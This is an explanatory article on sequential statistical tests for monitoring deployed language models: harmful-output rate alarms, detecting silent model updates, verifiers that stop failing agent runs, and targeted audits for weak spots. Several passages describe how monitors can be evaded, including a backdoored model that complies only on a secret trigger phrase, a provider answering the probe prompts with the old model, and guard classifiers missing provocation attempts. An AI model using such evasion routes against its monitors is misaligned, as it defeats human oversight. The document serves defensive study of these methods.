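Anytime validity doesn't require independent draws. The condition, as Zhou and colleagues state it, is that no multiplier can be negative and that, under the hypothesis being tested, each multiplier's expected value given everything seen so far can't exceed 1. For the gambler who tries to show that the rate is above 1%, the expected multiplier is 5c + 0.96(1 − c), where c is the probability that the next response is a non-refusal. This equals 1 when c is 1% and is lower when c is lower. The rate can therefore change from one response to the next, even in a way that depends on earlier responses, and the false alarm limit still holds as long as the rate never exceeds 1%.

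The condition is stricter when the hypothesis is a single exact rate. If every response has a 1% chance of being a non-refusal regardless of earlier responses, the yes/no labels are independent. A confidence sequence for a single constant rate therefore handles dependence no better than a binomial interval does. It does have an advantage with graded scores, because their average can stay the same while their spread changes.

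| Method | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Fixed-size test, or Wald's test with the safer boundaries | Given the past, a rate of at most 1% (for the false alarm limit) or at least 5% (for the false clearance limit) |
| Clopper–Pearson interval, or confidence sequence for a constant rate | The same rate for every response, whatever came before |
| Lee and colleagues; Feng, Shen and colleagues | Independent responses, and a judge with the same error rates in calibration and testing |
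| Gao and colleagues | Independent responses, each with some chance of a human check |
| Csillag and colleagues | A betting test that would be valid with true labels, and random human checks with known probabilities |
| Zhou and colleagues | A fixed list of items, from which the evaluator draws at random with known probabilities |
| Bonferroni or e-BH over many prompts | A valid test for each prompt; results for different prompts may depend on each other |

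Stored responses violate even the weakest of these conditions. After the first refusal, the next response has no chance of being a non-refusal, although the model's own non-refusal rate is still 5%.

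## What do monitors of deployed models gain from sequential tests?

Someone monitoring a deployed model can use a sequential test to check the results every day without false alarms accumulating. If the harmful-output rate jumps from 1% to 5%, the test can raise an alarm after about 100 labelled responses, roughly a quarter fewer than a simple daily test needs. Related methods detect when a provider has changed a model or an AI agent's current task is going wrong. Most of their guarantees cover only false alarms, so a monitor that meets them can still miss a lot of harm.

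### How monitoring differs from evaluation

Monitoring continues for as long as a model is in use, whereas an evaluation ends with a decision. Users supply the prompts, and the rate being monitored can change at any time. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) adds that correct labels may arrive late or never, and that teachers planning lessons use a model very differently from programmers. A change in who is using the model can therefore raise the overall harmful-output rate, even if the model stays the same.

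The news organisation ProPublica argued that COMPAS, a tool used in US criminal justice to predict reoffending, discriminated against Black defendants. Its developer defended it using a different definition of fairness. A monitor's operator can avoid this kind of dispute by writing down in advance what counts as harmful, what the limit is and which traffic it covers.

Checking every day also makes ordinary tests unreliable. Suppose the operator labels 100 randomly chosen responses a day and raises an alarm if four or more are harmful. At a true rate of 1%, the chance of a false alarm is 1.8% on any one day but 43% over 30 days.

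### Is the harmful-output rate above its limit?

The operator can instead run an e-process on the audited responses, which someone picks from live traffic and labels. If the limit on the rate of harmful responses is 1% and the gambler bets on a rate of 5%, each harmful response multiplies the gambler's wealth by 5 and each harmless one multiplies it by 0.96. Raising the alarm when wealth reaches 20 keeps the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%, even if the monitor runs for years and the rate varies below the limit.

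An alarm requires almost the same evidence as a flag in Wald's test, such as two harmful responses among the first seven. If the true rate of harmful responses is 5% from the start, the alarm comes after about 88 audited responses on average, and at least 95% of alarms come within 287.

Users see far more responses than the operator audits, so many harmful ones can reach them before an alarm. If the limit is one harmful response in 10,000 and the true rate is five times as high, an alarm takes about 8,900 audited responses on average, or three months at 100 a day. A model that gives 100,000 responses a day would produce about 4,400 harmful ones in that time. Doubling the share audited would halve that number.

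The bet on 5% is also slow to detect smaller violations. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use the same kind of likelihood ratio and warn that it may grow slowly, if at all, when the true rate is between the two rates in the test. Here, the wealth shrinks on average when the true rate is 2%, which is twice the limit. An operator who wants to detect such rates should spread the bet over several rates.

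### Has the rate gone up recently?

An e-process that starts at launch is slow to detect a later increase in the rate if the model behaves well at first. After 1,000 audited responses at a 1% rate, the logarithm of the wealth has fallen to about −25. If the rate then jumps to 5%, raising the alarm takes nearly 700 more responses instead of 88.

The CUSUM procedure, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, solves this by forgetting losses. If L is the multiplier for the latest response (5 or 0.96 here), the score after t responses is

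C_t = max(C_{t−1}, 1) · L

It is as if a new gambler joined with a wealth of 1 before every response, and the operator tracked only the richest one. The Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the wealth of all the gamblers instead:

M_t = (M_{t−1} + 1) · L

*E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) generalises both procedures. An e-detector is a nonnegative running score. If nothing has changed, its expected value at any stopping time is at most the expected number of responses so far. The gamblers' total wealth qualifies because one gambler joins per response and each has an expected wealth of at most 1. CUSUM also qualifies, because the richest gambler's wealth can't exceed the total.

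If the operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 10,000, the expected score at a false alarm is at least 10,000, so the expected number of responses before a false alarm is also at least 10,000. This guarantee is weaker than the 5% lifetime limit of an e-process, because a change detector that runs forever will eventually raise a false alarm, and the operator controls only how long that takes on average.

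A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but delays real ones. For CUSUM, the average delay after a jump from 1% to 5%, if the score was at its lowest when the jump came, is:

| Threshold, and guaranteed average number of responses before a false alarm | Average responses from the jump to the alarm |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 158 |
| 10,000 | 214 |
| 100,000 | 270 |

Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 56 responses to the delay.

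The guarantee is very loose for CUSUM. In this example, the actual average time to a false alarm is nearly 70 times the guaranteed time. With yes/no labels and a known limit, the operator can calculate the actual average and lower the threshold. A threshold of about 150 gives one false alarm per 10,000 responses on average and cuts the delay from 214 responses to about 110.

The daily test raises a false alarm about once in 5,400 responses and takes 135 responses on average to detect a jump to 5% that happens overnight. A CUSUM with equally rare false alarms takes about 100 responses, and it can raise the alarm in the middle of a day. The saving is useful but modest, because a daily batch of 100 happens to suit a jump of this size. A different batch size would be better for smaller or larger jumps, but the operator doesn't know in advance how large the jump will be.

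CUSUM also needs a rate to bet on, but *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) notes that a mixture of e-detectors is still an e-detector. The operator can therefore bet on several rates at once and keep the guarantee.

### Watching for changes nobody has named

The harmful-output rate won't reveal every important change. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that learns what is changing as it runs. Before each new text arrives, the monitor learns a scoring function that separates recent texts from older ones. It then bets that the new text will score higher than the average of a calibration set collected before monitoring began.

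That average is an estimate, so the false alarm guarantee is approximate and becomes exact only as the calibration set grows. In their experiments, 30 calibration texts were enough to keep false alarms as rare as intended.

They tested the method on clinical notes drafted by an AI scribe in a rheumatology department, using notes from the 60 days before and after a known model update. The adaptive monitors detected the update substantially faster than monitors with a fixed scoring function. One version, which used a language model to propose yes/no questions about the notes, was slower than the best but showed what had changed. After the update, doctors less often restructured the drafts or deleted unnecessary content. This change was largely an improvement, so someone still has to check whether a detected change is harmful.

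### Comparing a model with its earlier version

If the operator still has the old model, they can send the same prompts to both versions. A change in what users ask then affects both equally and doesn't cause an alarm. Richter, He and colleagues (2024), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, built a betting test for this. A scoring program rates each response from 0 to 1, for example for toxicity, and a small neural network φ learns from earlier scores how the two models differ. If b is the old model's score and b′ the new one's, the wealth after each prompt is multiplied by

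(1 + φ(b) − φ(b′)) / exp(ε)

The tolerance ε is the largest difference the operator is willing to ignore. Richter and colleagues define the difference as the highest average of φ(b) − φ(b′) that any allowed network could achieve. If this difference is at most ε, the expected multiplier is at most (1 + ε)/exp(ε), which never exceeds 1, so the usual limit on false alarms applies.

For yes/no labels, a tolerance of 0.01 allows the two rates to differ by about one percentage point, or a little more. Suppose the old model's non-refusal rate is 1% and the new one's is 5%. With no tolerance, the best bet takes about 200 prompts, each answered by both models, to reach a wealth of 20. With a tolerance of 0.01, it takes about 620. Testing the new model against a known limit of 1% takes about 88 responses, so an operator who already has a limit should use that test. Comparing the two models is more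 useful when nobody knows what the rate should be.

The researchers fine-tuned three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to remove their safety training, saving ten versions of each along the way. For Llama 3 8B, the test detected even the versions closest to the original almost 80% of the time within 2,000 samples, and it needed fewer samples for larger changes. When the researchers compared each original model with itself, the test raised false alarms less than 5% of the time.

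They also fine-tuned Llama 3 on five sets of unrelated tasks. They set a strict tolerance of 0.0038, which is how much the model's toxicity scores changed when they altered only its sampling settings. At that tolerance, the test detected all five fine-tuned versions in every run of 4,000 samples. One version, trained on tasks such as describing code and detecting stereotypes, had become more toxic than a version deliberately tuned to refuse less. Developers therefore have reason to run the test even on updates they expect to be harmless.

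Richter and colleagues compared their betting test with the standard Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, repeated after every batch. The standard test raised false alarms in 8.3% of runs for two of the three models, while the betting test never exceeded 4.2%. With 24 runs per model, those figures are two false alarms against one or none, so the experiment is weak evidence for the betting test, and the proof is a stronger reason to prefer it.

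Random noise in the scores slowed detection but did not prevent it. A more serious weakness is that the test can miss a change confined to a few prompts. If an attacker trains a model to comply only when a secret phrase appears, and the test prompts don't contain that phrase, no number of samples from those prompts will reveal the change.

### A cheaper sign that something has changed

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, detect changes to a model by sending the prompt "x", requesting one token of output, and recording the probabilities of the most likely first tokens. These probabilities vary slightly between identical requests, so the method compares their averages from two periods. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts the averages a little, even if the change is unrelated to the prompt.

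At GPT-4.1's prices, one such request an hour costs $0.14 a year. Of the study's two alternatives, comparing longer responses costs $146 and using mathematics questions costs $332. Chauvin and colleagues tested all three methods on 290 slightly altered versions of five open models. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the token method scored 0.915, the mathematics questions 0.878 and the longer responses 0.670. The confidence intervals for the token method and the mathematics questions overlap, so the token method's clear advantage over the mathematics questions is its price.

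The researchers then checked 189 commercial endpoints, the addresses through which customers use a model, every hour for more than four months. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of them, a rate of 0.86 per endpoint per year. Thirty-four of the suspected changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect the same name to mean the same model. None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change.

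These counts have no stated error level. The software compared each 24-hour period with the previous one and reported a change when the difference was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and large in absolute terms. That should make false alarms rare, but nobody could check the alarms. Of the providers the researchers contacted, two declined to share details and two didn't reply.

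An alarm from this method doesn't show whether the model has become more or less likely to refuse. In one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial change in the software that converts tokens to text. After an alarm, it makes sense to start a new refusal test.

The method also requires token probabilities, and only 23% of the reachable endpoints on the marketplace OpenRouter returned them. A provider who wanted to hide a change could recognise the one-letter prompts and answer them with the old model.

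### Is this agent run going wrong?

Rates describe many responses, but an operator may also want to stop a single response before it does damage. An AI agent can take dozens of steps on a task, and a second model, called a verifier, can score the agent's progress after each step. A sequential test can then treat the steps of that run as its samples.

*E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns the verifier's scores into a likelihood ratio. The software uses a few hundred labelled runs to estimate how much more probable a sequence of scores is in runs that fail than in runs that succeed. Ville's inequality would give the threshold if this ratio were exact. Because it is an estimate, the software records the highest ratio reached by each run in a separate set of successful runs, then sets the threshold high enough that few successful runs would cross it.

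Strict false alarm limits require many calibration runs. With the researchers' way of dividing the error, setting the threshold takes at least 116 successful runs for a 5% limit and 765 for a 1% limit. With fewer runs, the monitor never raises an alarm.

On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, they allowed false alarms in up to 40% of successful runs:

| Monitor | Successful runs flagged | Failing runs flagged |
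|---|---|---|
| Verifier's score, used directly | 60% | 84% |
| Estimated ratio with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's score with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |

E-valuator caught the most failing runs among the methods that stayed within the limit. But a false alarm rate of 31% is far too high for most uses. If 90% of an agent's runs succeed, almost four in five of the flagged runs would have succeeded.

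Stopping bad runs early also saves computation, though the advantage over skipping problems at random can be small. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens. Skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep about 84% of the accuracy for the same number of tokens. E-valuator's best result was 90% of the accuracy for 80% of the tokens, on one dataset.

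*Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) compared E-valuator with a much simpler monitor, which raises an alarm the first time the verifier's score falls below a fixed threshold, calibrated on labelled runs to limit false alarms. The simple monitor was competitive with E-valuator at catching wrong answers to mathematics problems, and it flagged them about halfway through, much earlier than E-valuator did. On harmful responses, each method caught more on one of the two datasets, and the simple monitor again raised alarms earlier.

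This seems to contradict the table, where a calibrated threshold caught fewer than half as many failures as E-valuator. The verifiers probably explain much of the difference. On HotpotQA, the verifier was a general chatbot asked to state a probability in words, and the calibrated threshold had a false alarm rate of only 12%, although 40% was allowed. Schirmer and colleagues used verifiers trained for the task, or at least for judging safety. Their measure of delay also counts only the failures that a monitor catches, so a monitor will look slower if it catches extra, difficult cases late.

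The quality of the verifier mattered more than the choice of test. With a verifier trained to spot harmful text token by token, the simple monitor caught nearly all the harmful responses in one dataset. On conversations in which people tried to provoke harmful answers, every monitor used the general safety classifier Llama Guard as its verifier and missed more than a fifth of the successful attempts. At a false alarm limit of about 30%, replacing a trained verifier with the model's own token probabilities, which take almost no extra compute, reduced the share of wrong answers caught from over 90% to about 50%.

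### Missed harm

A limit on false alarms does not by itself limit how much harm gets through, because a monitor that never raises an alarm meets it. Schirmer and colleagues also calibrated their threshold to limit missed failures instead. This worked, but a low limit on misses produced many false alarms. Sadhuka and colleagues tested E-valuator with a limit only on false alarms, but they note that swapping the two hypotheses would limit misses instead.

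An operator who monitors a rate has to specify what rate is unacceptable and calculate how many responses the monitor would take to detect it, such as 287 for a 5% rate. The operator can't calculate this number for an unspecified change.

Slow labeling also delays the alarm. If people take a week to label the audited responses, a model that gives 100,000 responses a day, 5% of them harmful, produces 35,000 more harmful responses before the alarm. Harmful responses may also take longer to label than harmless ones, so the first labels to arrive may make the model look safer than it is. The operator can avoid this bias by adding labels to the test in the order the responses were picked, but must then wait for the slowest labels. An automatic judge is faster, but its errors can set off the alarm even if the model never produces harmful output.

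### When the audited responses are not a random sample

The calculations for rate monitoring assume the operator picks responses at random, but many operators would rather inspect suspicious ones. If 0.5% of all responses are harmful but 5% of the suspicious ones are, an audit of suspicious responses sets off the alarm after about 88 labels, even though the overall rate is half the limit. The operator could correct for this by weighting the responses, as with random human checks of a judge's labels, but keeping a separate random sample to measure the rate is simpler.

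Targeted audits can instead test whether the model has a weak spot. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues define one as a group that makes up at least a chosen share of all inputs, here 5%, and on which the model performs below a limit. At each step, the auditor can pick any group, based on everything seen so far, and draws a random case from it. If the model has no weak spots, no way of choosing groups can increase wealth on average, so reaching a wealth of 20 shows, with the usual 5% error, that at least one exists.

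In simulations, an auditor who knew where the weak spot was typically needed 15 to 25 cases to confirm it. Another test used a system that extracts social information from clinical notes, with an accuracy limit of 83%. Its accuracy in the worst category was 58%, and an auditor who went straight to that category would need at least 17 cases on average. So few cases can be enough because the gap between 58% and 83% is large. Showing that a topic's non-refusal rate is 5% instead of 1% takes about 88 responses, even if the auditor picks the right topic at once.

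Passing a targeted audit is much weaker evidence than failing one. In the simulations, auditors who followed a plan fixed in advance often missed real weak spots, so the model passed, which was the correct result for those audits. The researchers prove that a pass shows the model has no weak spots only if the auditor would eventually find any that exist. They also prove that no valid test can do better than chance at declaring a pass before the auditor has used the full search budget, so an operator can stop early only after finding a problem.
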